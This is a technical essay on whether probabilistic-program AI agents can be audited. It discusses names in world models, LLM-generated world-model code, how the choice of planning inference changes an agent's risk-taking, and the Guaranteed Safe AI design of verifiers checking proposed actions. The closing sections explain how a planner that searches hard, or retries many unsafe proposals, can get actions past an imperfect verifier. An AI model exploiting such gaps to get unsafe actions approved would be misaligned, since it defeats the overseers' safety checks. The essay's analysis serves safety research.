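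These examples show that people can build very large models and keep them readable in parts. But people trust Unity because years of use have tested its names, not because they have read all of it. Developers study the part they need, and many would complain about an error such as gravity pulling objects upward. A program written last week for a single task has had no such testing, so its names deserve less trust even though it is much shorter. An auditor of an agent would also have to examine its goals and its method of choosing, neither of which an epidemic simulator has.

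### How large the world model has to be

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the structure of a much larger learned program would stay readable. He imagined one that covers the whole world, including the fact that tires are usually black, the custom of not wearing white after Labor Day, and the kinds of math problem in which a certain inequality is worth trying. Such a program might be a billion times more complicated than one that recognizes handwritten characters, another of Zhi-Xuan's examples. Byrnes also asked how anyone would put English labels on the intuitions that the physicist Ed Witten uses when thinking about mathematics.

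The commenter gwern proposed that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Zhi-Xuan disagreed. Byrnes thought gwern's claim was an exaggeration, since even the handwriting program is useful, and would say only that such a model is too simple for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

Byrnes also complained that the title of Wentworth's post was too strong. He compared a probabilistic program that needs M unlabeled parameters to solve a problem with a neural network that needs N. The program is obviously easier to understand if M is 5 and N is 5,000, but nobody can understand either if M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion. Byrnes would have preferred a title saying that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant messes too. Another commenter doubted that M is usually much smaller than N, arguing that flexible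 probabilistic models need about as many parameters as neural networks unless the builder understands the process being modeled very well or the data are too noisy to support anything but a simple model.

Byrnes's version of the claim is easier to defend than Wentworth's title, and it explains why Tom's agent seems so clear. The program has ten numbers, counting α, and five labels for options and outcomes. If someone deleted the labels, Tom could restore them in one short conversation. Restoring the labels in a model with a million nodes, at one minute per node, would take one person about eight working years, assuming every node corresponds to something with a name.

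A program synthesis researcher in the thread suggested decision trees that imitate other learned models as a readable alternative. Anyone can trace a decision back through the branches of such a tree. A skeptic answered that this wouldn't help much with a tree the size of a large language model, because nobody could predict what it would do in a new situation without running it. An auditor needs to make such predictions as well as trace past decisions.

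Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, describes a dilemma about the source code of an AGI. If programmers write facts about the world directly into the code, it becomes too long to understand, because even a fact as simple as the color of tires has exceptions. Some tires aren't black, and black ones look different under mud. If programmers leave the facts out, the code must contain a learning algorithm that finds them. That algorithm could be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which is still hard to understand. One reply was that people might still have hoped for an algorithm that stores its concepts in a known format, even if there were a billion of them, so that its structure would be interpretable without a complete set of names.

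Another reply was that most people would accept an unreadable world model as long as they could read the agent's values. Wentworth's argument is a problem for this reply, because the outcomes a utility function scores come from the world model. Reading that P is worth −10 doesn't help if nobody knows what P is. A short utility function is readable only if the parts of the world model it refers to are also readable.

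Readable code for a single task is still possible. A program that delivers parcels has to represent streets and deadlines, but it can leave out Labor Day. But Wentworth insisted that a fair comparison requires a probabilistic model that does everything a trained network does. People can't write such a model by hand, so a computer would have to generate most of it, and the labels would no longer come from someone who knew what each part was for.

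### World models that language models write

Researchers now have language models write world models as code. These programs often look readable because a language model can give every variable a sensible English name, whether or not the code it labels is correct.

Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026) did this in *CASSANDRA* for two simulated businesses, a coffee shop and an amusement park. A language model writes ordinary code for effects that involve no chance, such as the cost of new equipment. For quantities that involve chance, it proposes a diagram of named variables connected by arrows, similar to the sprinkler diagram. A search then adjusts the arrows, favoring diagrams that fit the recorded data and that the language model rates as consistent with a description of the business. At each node, a neural network turns the incoming values into a probability distribution.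 A reader can see that customer satisfaction affects the number of customers, but has to run the network to learn by how much.

The coffee shop has eight variables, and the diagram models six. The search found the effect of satisfaction on customer numbers, which the description didn't mention. It also added a false link between the coffee stock and the milk stock. Lymperopoulos and colleagues could recognize the mistake because they knew the simulator. The names make it harder for an outsider to notice, who might find the link plausible because coffee shops use coffee and milk together.

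The team also tested three other versions of the model, all with the same variables. One had no arrows between the chance variables, one linked them in a random chain, and one began its search from a random diagram without the language model's advice. These three and the full system predicted the next day about equally well, and the random chain had a slightly smaller error for customer numbers than the full system. Yet after 50 simulated days, the agent that planned with the full system had an average budget of 9,951, compared with 4,853 for the version without arrows, 1,670 for the random start and 988 for the random chain.

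An auditor who looked only at the variable names and the prediction errors would have seen no sign of a tenfold difference in results. The arrows caused that difference, which supports Zhi-Xuan's emphasis on structure. Wentworth's claim that a model's behavior doesn't depend on its labels is true of the finished model, but the labels affected which model the search produced. The language model based its advice on the variables' names and descriptions, and without that advice the search ended with a model that earned about a sixth as much.

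In the amusement park, the agent that used the full system avoided bankruptcy for 50 days in 95 percent of runs. The best agent that relied on WALL-E, a system in which a language model predicts what happens next, did so in 27 percent. The generated code also predicted with 94.5 percent accuracy whether an action would succeed.

Lymperopoulos and colleagues adapted an earlier code-writing system, WorldCoder, for comparison, and it never learned to calculate the total excitement of the park's rides. Each duplicate ride adds less excitement than the last, and the documentation doesn't give the formula. A reader who had studied the documentation could therefore easily miss a wrong formula in a sensibly named function for ride excitement. The comparison with recorded data revealed the error.

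*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses seven text environments, including mazes, household tasks, an online shop and the word game Wordle. A language model sees only recordings of earlier runs and a description of the environment, and writes a Python program that predicts what text will follow an action. Every program must contain the same five functions, with names like `predict_belief` and `correct_belief`. Because these names are chosen before the model writes any code, they carry the risk McDermott described, that a name may suggest something the code doesn't do.

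PatchWorld tests the program by replaying it against recordings. It sends the failures back to the language model for repair and accepts a new version only if it makes fewer or less serious errors. In one example from Bai and colleagues, a variable called `walls_visible` was suitably named, but the code was wrong and dropped the information about the walls from its prediction when something blocked a move in the maze. Passing the replay test doesn't prove that the names are right because, as Bai and colleagues note, many different programs can reproduce the same recordings, from tables of memorized answers to compact rules.

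They compared several ways of predicting the results of actions. The prediction score measures how well the words in the predicted text match the real text, with 1 as a perfect match.

| What predicts the result of an action | Prediction score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the agent doesn't look ahead) | none | 74.4% |
| A general language model | 0.64 | 75.7% |
| Word2World, a language model trained on the recordings | 0.85 | 63.5% |
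| POMDP Coder, a generated program | 0.50 | 74.5% |
| PatchWorld, rules only | 0.57 | 76.4% |
| PatchWorld, rules plus memorized text | 0.69 | 72.9% |

Zhi-Xuan had thought the harder question was whether readable models would be less capable. In this comparison, the readable, rules-only program did about as well as the general language model and used no tokens on predictions, while the language model used roughly 64,000 per task. Structure also helped the version with memorized text, whose success rate fell from 72.9 to 48.4 percent when Bai and colleagues removed the step that turns observations into explicit facts.

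The two-point lead of the agent with the rules-only program over an agent with no world model is weaker evidence, because it comes entirely from the mazes. Across the other six environments, the agent with the program averages 72.4 percent and the agent without a world model 72.9. In the household tasks, the program cut the success rate from 17.5 to 6 percent.

POMDP Coder, which Curtis, Tang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the closest of these systems to the programs in Evans and colleagues' book. It has a language model write probabilistic programs for tasks in which the agent can't see the full state of the world. The original version learns from recordings that include the hidden state, so Bai and colleagues had to adapt it to text alone, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Its predictions for Wordle scored 0.00, but the agent that used them solved every puzzle.

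An agent could score well on a task even if its program misrepresented the world, because the program doesn't choose the action. A language model proposes actions, the program predicts what would follow each one, and a language model makes the choice. A high task score is therefore poor evidence that the program represents the world correctly. An auditor who understood every line of the program would still not have examined the part of the agent that chooses its actions.

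Lymperopoulos and colleagues call their model "more interpretable" than one that relies on calls to a language model, and Bai and colleagues describe their programs as inspectable. Both descriptions are reasonable, since there is code to inspect. But the experiments in both papers measure prediction and task success, and neither main text gives the programs' length or reports a test with outside readers. Bai and colleagues print their programs in an appendix, so other people could run such a test.

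Such a test could borrow from controlled experiments on how well people read formal specifications. Some readers would get a program with its original names, others would get the same program with neutral names, and all would predict what it does after a series of new actions. The unrepaired maze program would be a good test case. If Wentworth and McDermott are right, readers who see `walls_visible` should miss the fault more often than readers who see `x3`.

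## The view that the inference method decides what the agent does

On this view, an agent's behavior depends on its written specification, the kind of inference, the computing budget, the horizon and the random seed. Someone who has read only the world model and the utility function knows the specification but not the other four, so they can't yet say how the agent will behave. They could predict the wrong action even if every name in the program is accurate, every probability in the world model is right, and the utility function is exactly what Tom wants.

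More computing power reduces sampling errors and allows a longer horizon, but it can't fix an unsuitable kind of inference, because the kind of inference determines which quantity the computer calculates. Even with unlimited power, an agent that runs an unsuitable kind gets an exact value for the wrong quantity.

### Two programs one line apart

An agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays +3 or −3 with equal chance. Two programs for this agent differ only in the `factor` line:

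```
reward of safe:      1
reward of gamble:    3 or -3, with equal chance

Infer, method "enumerate":
    draw safe or gamble with equal chance
    factor(alpha * average reward of the action)       averaging program
or  factor(alpha * reward in one simulated outcome)    single-outcome program
    return the action
```

Both programs enumerate every case, so neither has sampling error. With α = 1, the averaging program works like Tom's agent. The expected utility is 1 for the sure reward and 0 for the gamble, so their weights are e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1. The agent gambles with probability 1 / 3.72, or about 0.27.

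In the single-outcome program, a run that includes the gamble also includes its result, so there are three possible runs:

| Run | Starting probability | Factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| Gamble, win | 0.25 | 20.09 | 5.02 |
| Gamble, loss | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The two runs in which the agent gambles have 5.03 of the total weight of 6.39, so the agent gambles with probability 0.79. The same mistake made Tom's agent choose the Italian restaurant 62 percent of the time.

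The single-outcome program overestimates the chance of winning the gamble. Among its weighted runs with the gamble, 99.75 percent end in a win, although the chance in the world model is 50 percent. This happens because `factor` raises the weight of every run that ends well, whether the agent's action or a lucky draw produced the result. The average reward over all the weighted runs is 2.56, but an agent that follows this program earns only 0.21 on average, because it takes the sure reward 21 percent of the time and the gamble's average reward is zero. An agent that follows the averaging program earns 0.73.

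α also affects the two programs differently. In the averaging program, it only controls the noise. The agent prefers the sure reward at any positive α, and at α = 10 it gambles about once in 22,000 choices. In the single-outcome program, α affects which option the agent prefers. The agent usually takes the sure reward when α is below about 0.24 and usually gambles when α is higher. At α = 10, it takes the sure reward about once in 240 million choices. Evans and colleagues advise a large α for an agent that is supposed to act optimally, but in the single-outcome program a large α would make the agent's choices worse.

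Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derived the same effect for problems with many steps. If a program conditions on every step going well, its score for an action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp(V(s′)) ]

where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the value of the next state. An ordinary planner would add the plain average of V(s′) instead. For the gamble, the plain average is 0 and the logarithm gives 2.31. One very good outcome can dominate this formula even if terrible outcomes are likely, so the agent seeks risk. Levine's remedy is to hold the world model's probabilities fixed during inference, so that the agent can adjust its actions but not its luck.

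*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes this problem, "optimistic inference", as a known challenge for agents that condition on reaching a goal. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids it by inferring a distribution over whole policies, where a policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. The method rates each policy by its expected return, so it averages over chance outcomes before weighting any policy, as the averaging program does.

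*Social cognition* also uses the single-outcome pattern, so it isn't only a beginner's mistake. In one example, Sally wants a cookie from a machine that gives one 90 percent of the time for button b and 10 percent of the time for button a. The program picks a button at random, simulates one item and keeps the run if the item is a cookie. Sally therefore presses b with probability 0.9, and she gets a cookie in every run the program keeps, even when she pressed a. If she used the machine with those probabilities, she would get a cookie 82 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if she always pressed b. The chapter acknowledges that this way of choosing isn't optimal. It still ranks the buttons correctly, because there is only one good outcome and Sally chooses only once. In the gamble, the same method reverses the agent's preference because the outcomes differ in size.

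*Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (Tolpin and Dobkin, 2021) identifies related mistakes in published models with several agents, where one agent's luck includes what the others do. It simplifies a model of a sheriff chasing a thief to one in which Alice wants to avoid Bob, who goes to the first of two bars 55 percent of the time. Alice gets a reward of 1 if she avoids him, so her best policy is always to choose the second bar, for an expected reward of 0.55. The published algorithm has her choose it 55 percent of the time and expect a reward of 1, because it bases her decision on where the simulated Bob has already gone. If she behaved this way in reality, she would avoid him 50.5 percent of the time.

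Tolpin and Dobkin made a similar criticism of the book by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan. In the book's version, Alice and Bob want to meet, and each normally chooses the first bar 55 percent of the time. Conditioning on a meeting raises Alice's probability of going there to about 60 percent, although someone who cared only about meeting Bob should always go there. The criticism is weaker against the book, which aims to model people. But an agent controlled by this program would often go to the wrong bar.

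### One energy term and four entropy terms

These examples differ in where the program averages and where it conditions. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) puts such differences into a common mathematical form. Researchers use the phrase "planning as inference" for several different calculations. The paper lists publications under each, and Levine's tutorial appears under two. An auditor who finds the phrase in an agent's documentation therefore still doesn't know which of these calculations the agent performs.

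A planning problem contains actions, which the agent controls, and states, which depend partly on luck. The main kinds of inference treat them as follows:

| Kind of inference | Actions | Luck |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Adds up all sequences | Adds up all outcomes |
| MAP (maximum a posteriori) | Picks one sequence | Picks one outcome to go with it |
| Marginal MAP | Picks one sequence | Adds up all outcomes |
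| Planning | Picks the best policy | Adds up all outcomes |

In symbols, with x for the sequence of states, a for the sequence of actions, π for a policy and R for the total reward, they compute:

```
marginal        (1/λ) log [ sum over x and a of  P(x|a) exp(λR) ]
MAP             (1/λ) max over x and a of  log [ P(x|a) exp(λR) ]
marginal MAP    (1/λ) max over a of  log [ sum over x of  P(x|a) exp(λR) ]
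planning        (1/λ) max over π of  log [ average under π of  exp(λR) ]
```

The number λ controls how risk-seeking the agent is. As λ approaches 0, planning inference finds the policy with the highest ordinary expected reward. At larger values, it favors policies with a chance of a very high reward.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues showed that all four can be written as a search for a distribution q over states and actions. One can think of q as the set of futures the agent imagines. Each kind of inference looks for the q that maximizes

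F(q) = (1/λ) × [ −E(q) + H(q) ]

E(q) is the energy term. Its negative is the average, under q, of log P(x|a) + λR, which is high when the imagined futures are both probable and rewarding. This term is the same for all four. H(q) is an entropy term, and it differs. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 if one result is certain and log 2, or about 0.69, for a fair coin. With x now standing for the state at one step, x′ for the next state and a for the action between them, the entropy terms are:

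```
marginal        H(x1) + sum over steps of  H(x', a | x)
MAP             0
marginal MAP    H(x1) + sum over steps of  [ H(x', a | x) - H(a) ]
planning        H(x1) + sum over steps of  H(x' | a, x)
```

Here x1 is the first state, and H(x′ | a, x) is the uncertainty about the next state given the current state and action.

The gamble shows what these terms do. Let g be the probability that q gives to gambling, and w the probability it gives to winning if the agent gambles. At λ = 1, planning inference maximizes

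g × [ 3w − 3(1 − w) − (log 2 − H(w)) ] + (1 − g) × 1

where H(w) is the entropy of a coin that wins with probability w. The expression log 2 − H(w) is the cost of imagining odds other than 50-50. With w at its best value, 0.9975, the imagined reward is 2.99 and the cost is 0.68, which leaves 2.31. This is more than the sure reward of 1, so planning inference gambles every time. Marginal inference adds the entropy of the choice between the two actions, which favors spreading probability over both. The best g then falls to 0.79, the figure for the single-outcome program.

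So calling an inference method "planning" doesn't guarantee that the agent will have a sensible attitude to risk. A smaller λ increases the penalty for changing the odds, because the formula divides the penalty by λ. At λ = 0.1, the gamble is worth 0.44 and the agent takes the sure reward. As λ approaches 0, w returns to 0.5 and the gamble's value falls to 0. An auditor would need to know λ as well as the kind of inference.

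The choice of inference method matters much less when outcomes aren't random. If the first state is known and every action has exactly one result, the best policy amounts to a single sequence of actions, and there are no random outcomes to assume or sum over. MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference then find the same best value and the same plans, so an auditor of an agent that solves puzzles with fixed rules wouldn't need to know which of the three it used.

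Marginal inference still differs because it counts the ways to succeed. This does no harm in a deterministic world where every plan either succeeds or fails, because it keeps only successful plans. When outcomes depend on chance, it can make the agent choose a worse option. Suppose door A leads to ten buttons, one of which always opens a safe, and the agent knows which one. Door B leads to ten buttons that each open the safe 30 percent of the time. A good planner takes door A and always succeeds. Marginal inference gives door A a weight of 1, for its one working button, and door B a weight of 10 × 0.3 = 3, so the agent picks door B three times in four.

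The recursive program in Evans and colleagues' book avoids this because it runs a separate inference for each later choice and treats the agent as likely to press the right button. Merging these steps into one `Infer` call would change the agent's behavior without changing the world model or utility function.

### Plans that can't react

Marginal MAP handles luck better than MAP does, but it commits to its actions in advance. Suppose Tom's agent can book a table now or pay 0.5 to wait until the evening, when it will learn how good each kitchen is that night. If the two kitchens vary independently, the better of the two meals is worth 6.32 on average:

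0.01 × (−10) + 0.75 × 6 + 0.24 × 8 = 6.32

Waiting is therefore worth 5.82 after the cost, and booking the French restaurant now is worth 5.3. An agent that plans with policies waits.

An agent that uses marginal MAP books now, even with λ close to 0. It has to compare fixed sequences of actions, and the best one that includes waiting is "wait, then book French whatever happens", which is worth 4.8. Letting the agent plan again in the evening wouldn't help, because it will already have booked by then.

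This comes from the entropy term for marginal MAP, which equals the one for planning minus the mutual information between state and action. Mutual information measures how much the state reveals about what the agent will do. It is positive for an agent that reacts to events, so marginal MAP penalizes that agent. Exact marginal MAP is also intractable even for a simple chain of states and actions, where exact planning inference takes one backward pass and one forward pass.

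Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a task to show the problem. An agent moves among six positions and is rewarded only if it ends at the goal. It also controls a knob with settings from 0 to 5. At 5, it can move exactly where it chooses, but the right move depends on its position. At 0, every move leads to the goal. The reward is 1 with the knob at 5 and 0.33 at any lower setting. Turning the knob sends the agent to a random position away from the goal, and so does any action it takes while at the goal.

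The agent starts at the goal with the knob at 5 and has six actions. An agent that used an approximate form of planning inference left the knob alone and stayed away from the goal until its last action, when it moved there and earned a reward of 1. An agent based on marginal MAP spent its first five actions turning the knob down to 0 and earned 0.33, even though it replanned at every step. Its plans couldn't assume that it would see its position before choosing its last move, and a plan to wait and then make one particular move would succeed only one time in five. A perfect MAP agent averaged about 0.13.

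Someone who read the task's rules would probably predict the first agent's behavior. The second agent has the same world model and rewards, but it spends most of its time making the large reward impossible.

### How often the choice matters

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also generated 5,000 small decision problems with random dynamics, which give a better idea of how common the weakness is than a task designed to expose it. Each problem had four time steps and one all-or-nothing reward at the end. They sorted the problems by randomness, on a scale from 0, where every action has a certain result, to 1, where all results are equally likely. Because the problems were small, the team could compute the exact answer for each kind of inference and compare it with the answer from value belief propagation (VBP), their approximate method for planning inference.

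At high randomness, VBP estimated the best achievable result more accurately and chose better first actions than all the other kinds of inference, even though they were computed exactly and VBP was approximate. At low randomness, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP beat VBP. They compute almost the same thing as planning inference when a problem is nearly deterministic, so VBP's approximation error mattered more than that small difference. Marginal inference also chose good actions at low randomness, although its reward estimates were inaccurate.

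The team then used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, including elevators, road traffic and a network of computers that can fail. Each domain has ten problems of increasing difficulty, and each run lasts 40 steps. The setup followed Wu and Khardon's *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces* (2022), which had already separated the quantity an algorithm aims to compute from the method it uses to approximate that quantity.

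VBP was competitive with the best older methods in the four domains with randomness below 0.05, but it had no general advantage there. In the other two, Game of Life (0.18) and the computer network (0.23), it clearly beat the leading marginal MAP planner, a version of which came second in the 2018 competition. The kind of inference therefore made a visible difference in two of the six standard domains. All six were less random than the generated problems in which VBP did best.

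An auditor can use these results to judge roughly when the kind of inference matters. If the world model has little randomness, several kinds of inference will lead to similar actions. If it has a lot of randomness, and especially if good results depend on reacting to events, the auditor has to find out which kind the agent uses.

### Agents that look for information

More kinds of inference become relevant when an agent can give something up to gain information. Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes agents that seek preferred outcomes and also try to reduce their uncertainty. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) extended the entropy analysis to this theory.

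They start from marginal inference, written as a quantity to minimize, so adding an entropy now penalizes it. Adding H(a | x), the uncertainty about the action in each state, turns marginal inference into planning inference. Full active inference adds three more terms at each step:

```
2 H(y | x', θ)  -  H(x' | a, x)  -  H(y | x')
```

Here y is what the agent observes in the new state x′, and θ stands for unknown facts about the environment, such as where the holes are. The terms with y together penalize ambiguity (noise in the observations) and reward novelty (how much an observation would reveal about θ). The middle term changes how the agent treats uncertain movement.

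Nuijten and colleagues tested five methods in three small grid worlds, with 1,000 runs each. In Frozen Lake, the agent has noisy sensors for holes in the ice and can use a step to switch to a scan mode that makes all later readings nearly exact. In RockSample, it can check any of three rocks to see whether it is good, collect a rock for a reward or penalty, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among hidden pits and a monster, and a scan makes its readings more accurate for one step.

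| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning inference | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning plus the movement term | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier active-inference method | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full active inference | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In RockSample, five agents using different inference methods had the same map, rewards and option to check the rocks. Four walked straight to the exit every time. The agent using full active inference checked the rocks and collected 98.7 percent of the good ones.

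Switching from marginal to planning inference, which Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues emphasized, made little difference here. Most of the improvement came from the observation terms. The earlier active-inference method left out novelty and did well only in Frozen Lake, where scanning permanently improves the sensors. Two agents that use "active inference" can therefore behave quite differently.

In RockSample, all these methods hold the agent's beliefs about the rocks fixed while it plans, so the agent can't foresee that a good reading would change its plan. A collector therefore has no reason to check the rocks. An exact planner over beliefs, like the one that listens for the tiger before it opens a door, would foresee the change and check the rocks to earn more. RockSample therefore doesn't prove that an agent needs a special reward for information. The novelty term partly makes up for a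 simplification in the planning method, which a reader couldn't discover from the map and rewards.

### Making authors state the kind of inference

Defenders of readable code can apply their reply about visible settings to the kind of inference, because authors can write that down too. The averaging and single-outcome programs differ in a line that anyone can see. Nuijten and colleagues support this reply when they describe a planning method as "a three-way modeling choice". An author chooses a model of the world, decides which variables the agent controls, infers or observes, and picks the entropy terms. A better language could require authors to state all three before an agent runs.

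The entropy analysis makes this practical because each kind of inference takes up only one line. The language could also present the choice as plain questions about whether the agent may change its later actions in response to events, whether it should accept a lower average reward for a chance at a very high one, and whether it should value information for its own sake. Tom could answer these questions about his restaurant agent without knowing what entropy is.

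This reply is convincing for small programs that run exact inference, but it requires dropping part of the original claim. The gamble shows that what an agent knows and wants doesn't determine what it will do, even when the computer makes no errors. A reader also needs to know the decision rule, the part of the program that people without training are least able to check.

Larger problems also make it harder to run exactly the kind of inference that a label states. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues wanted ordinary expected reward in the competition, which requires λ = 0, but their algorithm often failed to settle on an answer at 0, so they used 0.3. They also began each calculation close to marginal inference and moved gradually toward planning inference, stopping just short of it. Nuijten and colleagues have no guarantee that their method settles on an answer, and they tuned one of its settings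 separately for each environment. In both cases, a label naming the intended kind of inference would be only approximately right. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends Nuijten and colleagues' method to agents that learn the probabilities in their world models, so the probabilities an auditor reads may change too.

Even a correctly stated λ can mislead a reader who doesn't know the scale of the rewards. Under planning inference with the original rewards and λ = 0.3, the gamble is worth 1.20 and the agent takes it. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues first rescaled all rewards to span a range of 1. If a programmer does the same here by dividing every reward by 6 but keeps λ at 0.3, the gamble is worth only 0.22 in the original units, and the agent takes the sure reward.

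## The view that proposed actions should be checked instead of the planner

An auditor who can't predict what an agent will choose may still be able to block its bad choices if the agent can only propose actions and each proposal must pass a check before it is carried out. A sound check will stop harmful proposals even if the planner uses a poor sampler, an unsuitable kind of inference or a neural network that nobody understands. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out this approach in detail. Two of its co-authors, Russell and Zhi-Xuan, also want agents to be readable, though this approach doesn't require it.

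Besides the agent, the design has a world model like the one in Tom's program, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the agent, or a particular output, meets the specification if the world model is right. In the best case, this guarantee is a proof certificate, which others can check by machine without repeating the search that found it.

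Dalrymple and colleagues want a safety specification that an agent can satisfy completely, so that it then has no reason to keep optimizing. An agent maximizing Tom's utility function, by contrast, always prefers a better dinner, however good the last one was. A limited specification can also be easier to write than a utility function. Tom may not know whether a bad meal is worth −10 or −100, but he knows he doesn't want an allergic reaction.

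### One dinner, step by step

In the version of Tom's problem with an allergy, one French meal in 10,000 causes a reaction. An agent that judges each restaurant from 1,000 simulated meals usually misses this and books French. Tom now adds a rule that the chance of a reaction at any one dinner must be at most 1 in 100,000:

```
agent proposes:      French
world model:         chance of a reaction after French     0.0001
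specification:       chance of a reaction, at most         0.00001
verifier:            0.0001 is too high, so refuse

agent proposes:      Italian
world model:         chance of a reaction after Italian    0
verifier:            0 is within the limit, so allow
```

The verifier gets the 0.0001 by adding up the probabilities of all the outcomes of a French booking that include a reaction. It never uses the utility function, α or the agent's samples, and the check would be the same if a neural network had made the proposal. If the agent keeps proposing French all evening, a backup rule applies and Tom eats at home.

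If a faulty sampler proposes the Italian restaurant every night in the original problem, without the allergy, the verifier allows it and Tom loses 2.1 points of expected utility per dinner. A failed sampler can therefore reduce performance without making the system unsafe, but only if the check is sound, the specification covers the harm in question, and the system can do something safe after a refusal. Tom can easily stay at home, but a self-driving car can't switch off its controller in traffic, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a simpler, trusted controller that can bring the car to a safe state.

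Checking one action at a time can also miss risks that add up. If Tom eats 1,000 dinners that are each exactly at his limit, his chance of at least one reaction is about 1 percent. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, has suggested a design in which the verifier checks whether the backup controller could still rescue the system after the next step or two. The verifier then doesn't have to examine the agent's whole plan, but someone has to establish which situations the backup can recover from.

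### What the world model has to be

If the Italian kitchen really causes a reaction once in 1,000 meals and the world model has 0, the verifier will approve a dangerous dinner. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if people managed to build it:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the code |
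| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models humans have written |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human domain experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

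A level 1 simulator may predict well and still be a poor basis for a guarantee. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a model that learns that collisions are more common in poor visibility. A safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility drops or a sensor degrades, which is a causal question. Zou adds that today's learned world models typically don't include operating assumptions or limits on uncertainty.

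Readable code matters most at level 3. Tom's two-row table could reach that level if an allergist and someone with the kitchens' records went through every number. Wentworth's objection applies in full here, because an expert who trusts a variable called `reaction_rate` without tracing where the number came from hasn't audited it. But these experts have a smaller job than someone who audits the agent, because they only have to judge whether the model describes the world, not work out what a planner would do with it.

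Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to be simpler than good policies in many domains, though they call this an empirical question. Their example is chess, whose rules are simpler than a program that plays it well. Chess is a favorable example because people invented its rules and wrote them down, and no one has a comparable set of rules for what happens on a busy street.

They favor probabilistic programs for world models because one program can combine explicit uncertainty, ordinary symbolic code and learned components. Language models can also write most of the program, which may be readable by default because the models learned from code that people wrote. Inference methods can then revise the program as data arrive, and get closer to the right answer with more computing power. The program's level depends on how thoroughly people audit it, so the same machine-written program could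 be at level 2, 3 or possibly 4. The paper identifies predictive accuracy as a main challenge. In a model with thousands of links, a full audit would have to catch mistakes like the false link between coffee and milk stocks in CASSANDRA.

The paper also gives a lower bound on safety when the model is imperfect. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe according to the model will be safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 0.90 over 100 steps and 0.37 over 1,000.

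### Allowing for more than can happen

A world model can support a guarantee without predicting exactly what will happen. It is a sound overapproximation if it includes every outcome that can happen, and perhaps others.

Suppose a delivery robot wants to cross a footpath, which takes 1.5 seconds, and a pedestrian is 6 meters from the crossing point. The world model assumes only that nobody on the path moves faster than 3 meters per second, and doesn't predict where the pedestrian will go. In 1.5 seconds the pedestrian can cover at most 4.5 meters, so the two can't collide whatever the pedestrian does, and the verifier lets the robot cross.

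With the pedestrian 4 meters away, the verifier rejects the action. Someone walking at 1.4 meters per second would cover only 2.1 meters, so most such rejections are unnecessary. If a programmer raises the assumed limit to 8 meters per second to allow for sprinters, the robot needs 12 clear meters and may never cross a busy path. If the limit stays at 3 meters per second and someone runs at 5, they can cover 7.5 meters and reach the robot, so the guarantee fails even though the proof contains no error.

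Dalrymple and colleagues propose to treat people in roughly this way. They doubt that a model of human behavior can be both readable and highly accurate. They would instead list a set of possible behaviors, without saying how likely each one is, and require the action to be safe for all of them. This keeps the model readable, but whether the agent can still do anything useful depends on how small the set can be while including everything people really do.

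### When the check itself relies on samples

Tom's verifier could add up all the outcomes because there were so few. In a larger problem it might have to estimate the risk by sampling. If it relies on 1,000 simulated French dinners, it will usually miss the allergy, just as the planner did, and approve the booking.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. The lower levels are increasingly thorough tests. At level 6, the verifier uses probabilistic inference that would cover every case if it ran forever, but nobody knows how much it has missed when it stops. Level 8 requires a formula for what remains uncovered after a finite run. Level 9 requires an upper bound on the true probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. They write that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. Their formal definition of a guaranteed safe system is looser because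 it also accepts guarantees that hold only in the limit, so a system could meet it with a verifier that misses Tom's allergy nine times in ten.

Sampling can reach level 8 in simple cases. If the simulated dinners are independent draws from the world model, about 300,000 of them without a reaction give 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. The French restaurant would produce about 30 reactions in that many dinners, so the verifier would almost certainly reject it. But many samplers for harder problems produce draws that depend on one another, so this calculation doesn't apply and the sampler needs statistical tests too.

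Errors in the check also matter more when the agent can try again. If a verifier wrongly passes 1 percent of unsafe actions, an agent that proposes 100 different unsafe actions has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, assuming the errors are independent. A planner that searches hard for high-scoring actions may find unsafe ones that the verifier wrongly passes.

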